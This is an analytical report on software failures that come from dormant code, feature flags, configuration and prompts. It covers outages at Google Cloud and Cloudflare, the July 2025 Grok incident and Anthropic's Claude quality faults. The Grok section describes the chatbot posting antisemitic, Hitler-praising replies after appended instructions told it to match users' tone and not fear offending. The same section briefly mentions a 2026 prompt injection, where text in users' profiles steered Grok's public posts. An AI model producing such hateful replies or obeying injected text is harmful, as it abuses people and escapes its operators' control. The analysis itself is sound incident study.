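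Google's updates in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) list the Vertex Gemini API, Vertex AI Search and Speech-to-Text among the affected products. Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs trained models for customers, recovered last, at 6.18 p.m. VentureBeat's *Cloud collapse* reported errors at Anthropic's Claude, login trouble at OpenAI, and problems at Replit, Windsurf and Character AI. The timing alone does not prove that Google's fault caused them all. The evidence is stronger for Workers AI, a service of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage that day to storage that partly depended on another cloud provider, and a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the affected services used Google Cloud.

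### What a staged rollout can measure

During a rollout, the share of requests that fail because of the new code is e × c, where e is the share of requests that run the code and c is the chance that it fails when it runs. If one request in 1,000 runs the new code and half of those fail, one in 2,000 fails. A region that handles a million requests will then produce about 500 errors, and engineers will probably notice.

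At Google, e was 0 during the rollout, so the new code caused no failures, whatever the value of c. The rollout would have looked the same even if the code crashed every time it ran. Waiting another week or adding more regions would have increased the number of requests, but e would still have been 0.

Under a common statistical rule, code that runs m times without failing has a failure rate below about 3/m with 95 per cent confidence, provided the runs are independent and typical of later use. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. Only runs of the new code count towards m, so if a server has handled a billion requests without running that code, m is 0 and the rule gives no limit.

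The rollout provided evidence that the new version could start and that its older functions still worked. Engineers can see what else a rollout covers by recording which lines of the program run, and they can hold back the release until the new lines have run at least a few times. Even that might not have caught this fault, because a policy with every field filled in could have run the new code without producing a null pointer. The simplest test would have been to give the code a policy with each field blank in turn, which takes ten tests for a policy with ten fields.

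Google's report states that a feature flag would have let engineers catch the fault in staging. This is true only if they had also supplied a policy that triggered the fault, because turning on the flag would not have created one. A flag would more certainly have limited the damage. If the feature had been on only for internal projects when the blank policy arrived, customers' requests would have skipped the faulty code.

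Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", which means it will let requests through if a check breaks down. This works for quota checks, because a failure would allow some excess use for a while, but it would be dangerous for permission checks, because a crash could give strangers access to private data.

### Off-switches that nobody has tried

Google's red button worked when engineers needed it, but an off-switch at Cloudflare caused an outage on 5 December 2025. Websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for around 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

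Cloudflare runs a firewall that inspects requests before they reach its customers' websites. Its engineers were increasing the amount of each request the firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in the web software React. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a "killswitch", a function for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. They had used the killswitch several times before and followed the standard procedure.

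Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects some requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second set of rules, and the testing tool used it to try out new rules. Nobody had applied the killswitch to a rule with this action before. The killswitch correctly skipped the second set of rules, but another part of the program then tried to store the results in an object that did not exist, because the action had not run. This caused an error, and the server sent the visitor an error message instead of the website.

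The later code relied on every "execute" rule having such an object. This was true for years, until the killswitch made it false. Cloudflare had already written a replacement in Rust, which has stricter checks on missing values, and the error did not occur there. Only customers who were still on the older version and had a particular set of firewall rules lost service.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes Cloudflare as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Off-switches are especially prone to such failures because they are usually dormant, so operators collect little evidence that they work. Cloudflare's killswitch had a good record, but it had never been used on "execute" rules.

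Cloudflare names four typical actions. Testing each with the killswitch on and off takes only eight tests. Operators can also test their off-switches on a few servers at a quiet time. This carries a small risk of causing an outage, but engineers would be watching and few customers would be affected. Cloudflare's engineers lacked this protection because they turned off the tool through a system that sent the change to every server within seconds.

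A similar problem may have affected the safety filter behind Google's Gemini models on 27 February 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change to the filter caused errors for users of every Gemini model on its Vertex AI service for almost two hours. In its preliminary report, Google wrote that the change "enabled a code path" that handled certain requests badly, which suggests dormant code. In the final report, it wrote that the change "created code paths", so it is unclear whether the faulty code was already there.

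### How stale flags accumulate

After the June outage, Google decided to put every change to its critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default. This should limit the damage from the next fault, but each flag adds a code path that can sit unused, as Power Peg did at Knight Capital for nine years. The benefit depends partly on whether engineers remove flags that are no longer needed.

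In two large open-source projects, they have not kept up. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced the flags of Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, and GitLab, a platform for software development. The flags in both projects are meant to be temporary.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
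| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Active in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median life of a flag | 734 days | 185 days |

Hodgson advises removing most release flags within a week or two, yet even GitLab's median is about 26 weeks. The Kubernetes totals may also overstate removals. Tërnava counted lines added to and deleted from a file, so a flag could count as both removed and added when developers reformatted or reordered the list. Three such clean-ups appear to account for about 200 of the 603 additions. Excluding these changes, the count would show over 60 per cent more flags added than removed, instead of 35 per cent, but the number of active flags would be the same.

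Other projects remove flags faster. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) cites a study of 12 Python projects in which 75 per cent of flags were removed within 49 weeks. The same study found that some of the long-lived flags had been meant to be temporary.

Removing a flag brings the developer little immediate benefit, so it is easy to put off. One practitioner quoted in *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) said of such work that "it's always next week". At Slack, developers must give a removal date when they create a flag, and they receive an alert if the flag is still there after that date.

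It can also be hard to tell whether a flag is stale. In *Introducing Piranha*, Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan (2020) explain that at the ride-hailing company Uber, a flag that is on for all users may still serve as a kill switch, and the developer who would know may have changed teams or left. They also warn that an error in the system that stores the flags could make obsolete code run again.

The unused code is often small. Rahman's *Feature Toggle Usage Patterns* found that dead flags in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, covered an average of four lines. Size is a poor guide to risk, though, since the faulty code at Cloudflare was three lines long.

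### A million combinations

With n independent flags there are 2^n combinations, so ten flags have 1,024 and twenty have 1,048,576. Testing every combination of twenty flags would take 12 days at one second per test. The 155 active flags in Kubernetes would have about 5 × 10^46 combinations, far too many for any computer to test.

These figures overstate the practical problem, because flags in separate parts of a program often don't affect each other. Many failures also require only a particular pair of settings, and eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair among 20 flags. Tests like these would have exposed Cloudflare's error if they had treated the killswitch and the "execute" action as two settings. But they could miss a failure that requires three settings at once, and they would not have revealed Google's fault without a blank policy.

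Removing a flag halves the number of combinations, so removing 5 of the 20 would leave 32,768. It also removes the unused path, so tests no longer have to cover it.

### How well automatic removal works

Large companies have automated the removal of unused code. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) reports that a tool called SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines in five years. At Google, a tool called Sensenmann proposes deletions for engineers to review. Norman (2023) reports that Sensenmann submits over 1,000 deletions a week and has deleted nearly 5 per cent of the company's C++ code.

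These numbers do not show how well a tool handles stale flags. Sensenmann, for example, looks for libraries that no program includes. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports that SCARF's requests to engineers explain why the code is "provably dead". But the code behind a stale flag is usually still part of a working program and would run if someone changed the flag. To remove it safely, a tool must know which setting to keep.

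Uber's Piranha tool takes the name of a flag and the setting to keep, finds where the program reads the flag, and deletes the code that can no longer run. It then sends the change to the flag's author. Between December 2017 and May 2019 it produced changes for 1,381 flags. More than 85 per cent of the changes compiled and passed the tests, and developers accepted 65 per cent without edits. The gap was partly due to the roughly 12 per cent of changes that developers had not dealt with. InfoQ (2020) reports that 99 per cent of changes in Objective-C passed automated tests, compared with 71 per cent in Java.

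Piranha depends on recognisable patterns in the code. The delivery company DoorDash found that Piranha did not suit its programs, which spread a flag's name, the code that reads the flag and the code that acts on it across different files. DoorDash has more than 56,000 flags, of which 1,659 were stale in May 2026, and creates about 2,300 a month. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how the company now uses AI agents to remove stale flags. One agent finds every reference to a flag and looks up its live setting, then an engineer confirms which setting to keep. A second agent edits the code, updates the tests and runs them.

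Chandratre and Datar examined the 50 most recent removals:

| Complexity of the removal | Accepted unchanged | Accepted after revision | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Complex | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79, while the company estimated that an engineer would need one to two hours. At that price, one attempt at each of the 1,659 stale flags would cost about $8,000. In the five failures, the agent removed most of the unused code but missed one or two links in a long chain of files, and an engineer had to finish the removal.

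Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from any of the 50 changes. By the 3/m rule, this is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, or roughly 100 faulty changes among 1,659. They also give two different accounts of the 14 revisions. In both, six were due to insufficient test coverage. In the first, the other eight were due to leftover code. In the second, six of those eight were due to incorrect changes to tests and only two to leftover variables. The difference matters because a wrongly changed test can hide a fault, which is more serious than the untidiness that leftover code mostly causes.

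Google had similar difficulty with tests when it used Gemini to remove old experiments. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) reports that the model correctly deleted tests for settings that could no longer occur. The hardest cases were tests that covered several flags and were still partly needed. Google left some of these to human reviewers.

The most dangerous mistake in removing a flag is to keep the code for the wrong setting. Suppose a flag is off by default in the code, but operators turned it on for every customer a year ago. A tool that reads only the code would delete the version customers use and bring back the old one. DoorDash's agents avoid this by checking the live setting, which Chandratre and Datar consider one of the most valuable parts of the design.

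Nobody can tell from a flag's live setting what the flag is for. DoorDash classes a flag as stale if the code still refers to it and nobody has changed it for 90 days, unless it is on a list of exceptions or already archived. An emergency off-switch can go unchanged for that long, so an automatic search could mark it for deletion unless it is on the exceptions list. Uber lets the flag's author reject the deletion for this reason, which works as long as the author remembers what the flag was for.

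## Grok in July 2025 and the return of deprecated instructions

Old instructions written in plain English can come back into use, just as old program code can. According to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, this happened to its chatbot Grok on 8 July 2025. Grok replies publicly when users of the social network X, which xAI also owns, ask it a question by typing "@grok" in a post. That day many of its replies were antisemitic, and some praised Hitler. xAI blamed a software update that had added deprecated instructions (withdrawn from use but not deleted) to the model's input.

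### xAI's account of the 16 hours

xAI posted its explanation on 12 July, and a website titled *Groks instructies* reproduces it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code "upstream" of the bot. The update set off an "unintended action" that appended eleven instructions. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and turned the bot off at about 3.13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also reported that text replies seemed to stop that afternoon.

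Several of the eleven lines look harmless, such as the instructions to reply in the language of the post and to admit when guessing. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI blamed. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

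The statement contains no results from these experiments. Removing one line at a time takes only eleven experiments, but it can miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, removing just one changes nothing. Eleven lines, like eleven feature flags, have 2,048 combinations, and each would need several runs because a model's answers vary. An outsider repeating the work would also need the exact text, but the statement gives the first of the three lines in two slightly different wordings.

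### How a request to match the tone can backfire

A language model produces its answer from all the text it receives. For a bot on X, this includes the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the posts in the thread. Suppose the railway firm runs such a bot. A passenger writes a sneering post about people from the next town who crowd the morning train, then asks the bot how full the train is. If the firm's system prompt tells the bot to be polite whatever the passenger writes, the bot has a fixed standard to follow. If the firm instead uses the prompt to tell the bot to reflect the tone of the post, the bot has a sneering tone to copy, even though nobody told it to insult anyone.

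The effect can build up because each reply becomes part of the text for the next one. If a thread starts with one hostile post and one neutral post, three hostile replies from the bot raise the hostile share from half to four-fifths. xAI reported that the instructions reinforced hate speech already in a thread. CBS News described conversations in which Grok admitted that it had misidentified someone and then kept making antisemitic comments about that person.

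80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction of the incident, suggests that something similar may have happened across threads. Screenshots of the worst replies spread quickly on X, and Grok could search X for current posts. This is a reasonable guess, but outsiders do not know exactly how Grok uses its searches.

The instruction to match a post's tone explains some replies less well. The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to a report reproduced in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). In one widely shared case, a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name posted a cruel comment about children killed in a Texas flood. Grok's reply added an antisemitic remark about the surname (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The instruction could account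 for the reply's hostility, but the choice of target must have come from another source, such as other posts Grok had found or associations it had learned in training.

### How dormant instructions differ from dormant code

Like the code that Knight Capital's reused flag reactivated, xAI's old instructions had no effect until another change brought them back. But engineers have fewer ways to catch problems in English instructions than in code. A compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, will reject code that calls an undefined function. It cannot find every conflict of meaning in a program, and it does not check for conflicts between English sentences.

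Old and new instructions can also apply at the same time. In many configuration files, a later setting replaces an earlier one, but a sentence added to a prompt leaves the earlier sentences in place, and the result depends on how the model reconciles them. In early July, xAI's published prompt allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were "well substantiated", while the appended line about not being afraid to offend had no such condition.

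The effect of an instruction also depends on the model, so an instruction that worked well with one model may need testing again with the next. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was confident that adding the published line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like the posts of 8 July. He was relying on experience with those models and did not cite a test.

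One of the eleven lines told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", words that also appeared in the prompt described in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* in May. 80,000 Hours cites "decent evidence" that xAI quietly introduced a new reasoning model on the weekend before the July incident. If it did, Grok's behavior with that line in May was poor evidence of the line's effect in July, because both the model and the surrounding instructions had changed.

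xAI's usual tests might not have applied to the update. By its own account, the company tests each new model alone and then tests it with the bot's prompt, using a range of the personas found on X. The July update changed code upstream of the bot, and xAI did not disclose whether it ran the same tests on it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, recommends regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to find anything that has got worse (The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk's rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale* (2025)).

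A simpler check would compare the fixed part of the model's input with an approved copy. It would detect eleven extra lines however they got there. It would not show whether the lines were harmful, but somebody would have to explain them before the bot could continue posting.

### The public prompt change and the role of training

Many people suspected that a different set of instructions had caused the incident. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed its published prompt to tell Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. It deleted the second instruction after the incident, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. A user quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that a larger change around the same time had also removed warnings about X posts and search results. Removing those warnings could have made Grok more likely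 to follow hostile posts, regardless of its other instructions.

The timing favours xAI's explanation. 80,000 Hours compares Grok's replies to Polish users on consecutive days. On 7 July, when the published change was already in place, Grok gave neutral answers and did not react to provocation. The update took effect at 8 a.m. on 8 July in Poland (11 p.m. on 7 July Pacific time), and later that morning Grok was posting vulgar abuse about a politician. These are selected replies, though, and a proper comparison would need a random sample from before and after the update.

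However, Mowshowitz describes Grok repeating antisemitic claims about Hollywood after the 4 July weekend, before the worst posts appeared. The update cannot have caused any of these replies posted before 11 p.m. on 7 July.

Other experts considered Grok's training. Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget that a change in training was more likely to be the cause than a system prompt. However, he was judging only the published line, because xAI had not yet disclosed the other eleven lines. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. He also thought one sentence in a prompt could fundamentally change a chatbot's replies.

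In *Elon Boasts of Grok's Incredible Cognitive Power*, Tangermann relays a more specific account that a person who had worked closely with Grok models gave The Information. This person thought that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the new version on X seemed to lack some controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training. This is compatible with xAI's explanation, because the appended instructions could have triggered the model's responses and stronger controls might have prevented them.

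Musk also implicated the model, writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025)). However, xAI said in a statement the same day that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

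### What "independent of the underlying language model" can establish

Read narrowly, xAI's phrase means that the update did not change the model's weights, which is easy to believe. xAI reported that no other service using its models was affected, and Mowshowitz found that all reports described the private version of Grok as behaving normally. But the private version may have used different instructions or a different model, so its normal behaviour does not prove that the weights were unchanged.

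In a broader sense, the phrase could mean that the model played no part. Experiments that only add or remove instructions cannot establish this, however carefully xAI ran them:

| | Without the appended lines | With the appended lines |
|---|---|---|
| Grok model used on X | Normal replies, according to xAI | Antisemitic replies |
| A different model | Not in xAI's statement | Not in xAI's statement |

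The first row is evidence that the lines affected this model. Only the second row could show whether another model would have handled them safely. If so, the combination of text and model caused the posts, and xAI could have prevented them by changing either one.

The New York Times used xAI's API to ask Grok 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Changing the prompt alone can therefore change a model's answers considerably, though not always in the direction the developer wants.

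Anyone could add the eleven published lines to a prompt, but an outsider could not reproduce xAI's upstream code or be sure of using the model that ran on X that day. A provider may also add text that the tester cannot see. Willison (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 received the current date from a hidden prompt, even when he supplied his own system prompt.

Outside investigators examined the losses of Ariane 5 and Knight Capital, but the explanation of the Grok failure comes from xAI itself. The company had the code and records, but it also had an interest in describing the fault as small and repaired. Its statement is still useful evidence because it includes embarrassing details and exact times, some of which match what other people observed. However, it does not identify the "unintended action" that appended the lines or explain why the running program could still access the old text.

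xAI had also given narrow explanations before. In February 2025 it blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May it blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Each explanation may be true, but three such incidents in six months point to a weakness in how the company controlled its prompts. A former employee told the Financial Times, in the article carried by The Irish Times, that staff were trying to push Grok towards a particular view without enough safety testing.

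In a letter of 21 July published by the U.S. Senate (2025), members of Congress from both parties asked which tests xAI had run before the 4 July update and whether any had shown signs of antisemitism. xAI's public statement covers only the 7 July update, so it contains no answer to these questions. A full inquiry would need a record of the exact text sent to the model, the model version and the code that assembled the text.

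### Whether the remedies held

xAI deleted the appended instructions and reported that it had "refactored the entire system", which means reorganising the code. It simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies, added monitoring and new checks before release, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. It had already announced on 8 July that it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. Such a filter works outside the model, like the fuse in Kästner's toaster.

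Publishing the prompt provides less protection than it seems to. xAI had already promised in May to publish its prompts, along with measures to stop employees changing them without review. Yet the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the "tell it like it is" line xAI blamed in July was absent from the history of its published prompts. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of by hand. Automatic publishing could still miss a line that other code adds later, unless xAI published the complete text the model receives. xAI's GitHub page still listed a public collection of prompts in October 2025.

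The nickname "MechaHitler" reappeared within days of the incident. When users asked Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, for its surname, it searched the web and found the meme. Deleting the old instructions had not removed the posts they helped to produce, and the new model could read those posts or articles about them. According to the xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company responded by changing the prompt. One new line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

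xAI also soon restored the permission for politically incorrect claims, which it had deleted after the incident. The revised prompt in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* allowed them if they had support from empirical evidence rather than anecdotes. This was a stricter condition than before, but its effect still depended on how the model judged evidence.

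In August 2026, Grok again posted offensive messages, including false accusations against Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) links them to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that the model will read. An earlier IBTimes UK report traced the messages to text in users' profiles. Text written by X users could therefore still steer Grok's public posts more than a year after xAI had reorganised the system to prevent it. This was a different fault from the one in July 2025, and it is not evidence that the deprecated instructions had returned.

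## Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025

In August 2025, three faults began to degrade some of the answers given by Claude, a family of language models made by the AI company Anthropic. The service kept running and most answers were normal, so the problem was less obvious than the one in Grok's replies on 8 July, which any reader could see. Anthropic took weeks to find the faults, which were in the software that distributes requests and picks each word of the output, not in the models' weights. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account.

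| Fault | Models affected | Started | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Stray characters | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Most probable word lost | Haiku 3.5, probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) |

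### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens. Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a million-token window and had configured some servers for it. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers. Those requests got worse answers, though McAllister does not explain what in the configuration caused this.

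On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, up from 0.8 per cent originally. The change would probably have been harmless if both types of server had handled short requests equally well.

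The routing was also "sticky", so once a server had answered one message, it was likely to receive the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 users send 20 messages each, and 0.8 per cent of the messages, or 160, go to the wrong servers. If the router picks a server afresh for every message, about 150 users get a worse answer, and nearly all of them get only one. If it keeps each user on the first server, 8 users get 20 worse answers each and the other 992 get none. The average is the same, but those 8 users would reasonably conclude that the model had deteriorated, and the others would not understand their complaints.

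About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This can happen even when only a small share of requests is misrouted, because people start many conversations. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who starts 45 conversations has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

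In Kim and Kang's test of GitHub tools, sticky routing prevented errors because each server worked correctly alone and only mixing them caused problems. But Claude's long-context servers themselves gave worse answers to short requests, so sticky routing prolonged the harm.

### Stray characters

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some of Claude's code had obvious syntax errors.

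According to a status notice quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025), Opus 4.1's answers were degraded for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic rolled back an update to the model on 28 August. The dates match those of the stray characters. If this was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

### How a sampler chooses the next token

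A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A separate routine, the sampler, discards the unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense, then picks one of the rest at random, weighted by probability. Top-k selection finds the k most probable tokens so that the sampler can discard the others.

Suppose a model has to continue "Water freezes at zero degrees" and has only four tokens to choose from. With k = 3, the sampler keeps three of them and scales their probabilities up to a total of 100 per cent:

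| Next token | Model's probability | Exact top three | Small error at the bottom | Top token lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 80% | 81% | 83% | 0% |
| centigrade | 15% | 15% | 16% | 75% |
| Fahrenheit | 4% | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| Kelvin | 1% | 0% | 1% | 5% |

Claude's sampler used a slightly different cut-off, called top-p. It kept the most probable tokens until their probabilities added up to a threshold, typically 99 or 99.9 per cent. In the example, a threshold of 99 per cent keeps the same three tokens. The sampler still has to find the most probable tokens, which is harder because a Claude model is spread over tens of chips, each holding part of the data.

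Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which was much faster but could make mistakes among the least probable tokens. This was reasonable because such mistakes change the result very little, as when the sampler confuses Fahrenheit with Kelvin in the fourth column. The fault instead made the sampler lose the most probable token, as in the last column. The chance of a wrong answer then rises from 4 to 25 per cent, and the other answers are still right because "centigrade" means the same as "Celsius".

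### The workaround that hid a compiler fault

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the sampler on TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the sampler should always choose the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround, which avoided the problem without removing its cause.

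They later found a cause in XLA, the compiler for these chips. To save time, it was allowed to calculate some steps with more digits than others. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable. In a made-up example, one step records the highest probability as 0.802 and another rounds it to 0.80. If the sampler keeps only tokens that reach 0.802, it discards the most probable one.

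On 26 August 2025, the engineers installed a rewritten sampler that dealt with this disagreement, and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been accidentally hiding a second fault in the approximate top-k operation. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. Removing the workaround allowed these errors to reach users.

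The engineers' reasoning was not careless, since they had found and repaired a real cause that explained the symptom from December. But a workaround can suppress a symptom whatever its cause, so the following months without the symptom were not evidence that it had only one cause. The Therac-20's protective circuits had similarly concealed a programming error until AECL reused the software in a machine without those circuits.

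Before removing a workaround, engineers can switch it off in a test and look for the old symptom under as many conditions as possible. For example, if a fault always appears at 4 of 64 possible batch sizes, a tester who tries three sizes at random has an 82 per cent chance of missing it, while testing all 64 would find it.

The real fault was intermittent, depending on which operations ran before or after it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also depended on batch size, so the number of other requests the server was handling could affect a user's answer.

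Anthropic rolled back the new sampler for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the problem as resolved on 9 September, but three days later Anthropic added that Opus 3 was also affected. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the fault in that model. The rollback presumably restored the workaround, which would have hidden the compiler fault again without repairing it.

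For a lasting repair, Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one and made more of the calculation use the same precision. It also worked with the XLA team on the compiler. During the investigation, the engineers found that exact top-k no longer slowed the system prohibitively. The reason for accepting an approximation had therefore weakened before the failure, but nobody had checked. A periodic speed test of the exact version could have led Anthropic to drop the approximation earlier, removing the fault before it was discovered.

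### Why detection took weeks

Claude's routing error lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix. A monitor that counts failed requests will not detect poor answers, because the server has still responded. When Google's Service Control crashed in June 2025, by contrast, requests failed everywhere and engineers found the cause within 10 minutes.

Anthropic relied mainly on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, along with spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These did not detect the problems users were reporting. McAllister says this is partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake, a reason specific to language models. For example, a programming agent that writes a line with a syntax error may read the error message, correct the line and pass the test. The user waits longer and pays for more tokens, but the score is the same.

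A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect in an average score. If Sonnet 4 normally solved 80 per cent of a set of tasks but only 70 per cent on the wrong servers, sending 0.8 per cent of the tasks there would lower the average score by 0.08 percentage points. Chance alone moves a score by about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. For 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points. Testers would need about a million tasks for the 0.08-point drop to be twice the chance variation. Even at the 16 per cent peak, the average would fall by only 1.6 points. But if testers sent all 500 tasks to the long-context servers, the score would fall by the full 10 points, more than five times the chance variation.

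Users' complaints were inconsistent and looked like random variation because three faults overlapped, each with its own symptoms and rate. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and customers can also reach it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The two sampling faults did not affect those services. The routing error affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and fewer than one in 250,000 on Google's, so someone using Claude through Google Cloud could truthfully report no problem.

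Complaints of this kind are also weak evidence. Willison noted that they are often unfounded, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports of early August from normal variation in user feedback. Complaints surged on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company had no clear way to match reports with recent changes and did not immediately connect the two. A list of changes beside a graph of complaints would have made the coincidence easier to see, though operators of a busy service make many changes, most of them harmless.

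Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic restricts when and how its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore lacked many of the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. Loosening the rules would weaken users' privacy, and it might not have helped much with the compiler fault, since the same prompt could succeed on a second try.

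McAllister also denied that Anthropic ever lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders cannot fully check this because they do not see how the company runs its servers. Part of the technical account is easier to check, because Anthropic gave the XLA engineers a short program that reproduces the top-k fault.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation of a model from a broken one. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Tests on a separate system can miss a routing error because their requests may never pass through the faulty router. The calculation above suggests that tests on the live systems will work much better if engineers compare the results for each type of server instead of averaging them.

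Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its process for installing software. The check is easy to run and looks for a known symptom, but it would not detect the loss of the most probable token, because the model usually then produces a plausible word in the right alphabet. To detect that error, engineers could run the approximate and exact operations on the same probabilities and confirm that both return the same most probable token. The company also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep sending reports.

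### A hidden bug in Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced another decline in quality to three changes in Claude Code and related products. One of them resembles the compiler fault, because unrelated software hid the bug from the people looking for it.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can refer back to why it made a change. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the program clear it again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of its decisions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

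The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a tester who started a fresh session would not see it. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

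Removing the workaround in 2025 exposed an existing fault, whereas the 2026 bug was new, and the display change hid it from testers while it was already affecting some customers. The 2026 bug was in the product around the model, so developers who called Claude directly through the API were unaffected. The evaluations Anthropic had improved after the first incident did not initially reproduce the 2026 problem, which suggests that testing how well servers run a model gives limited protection against faults in the program that prepares its input.

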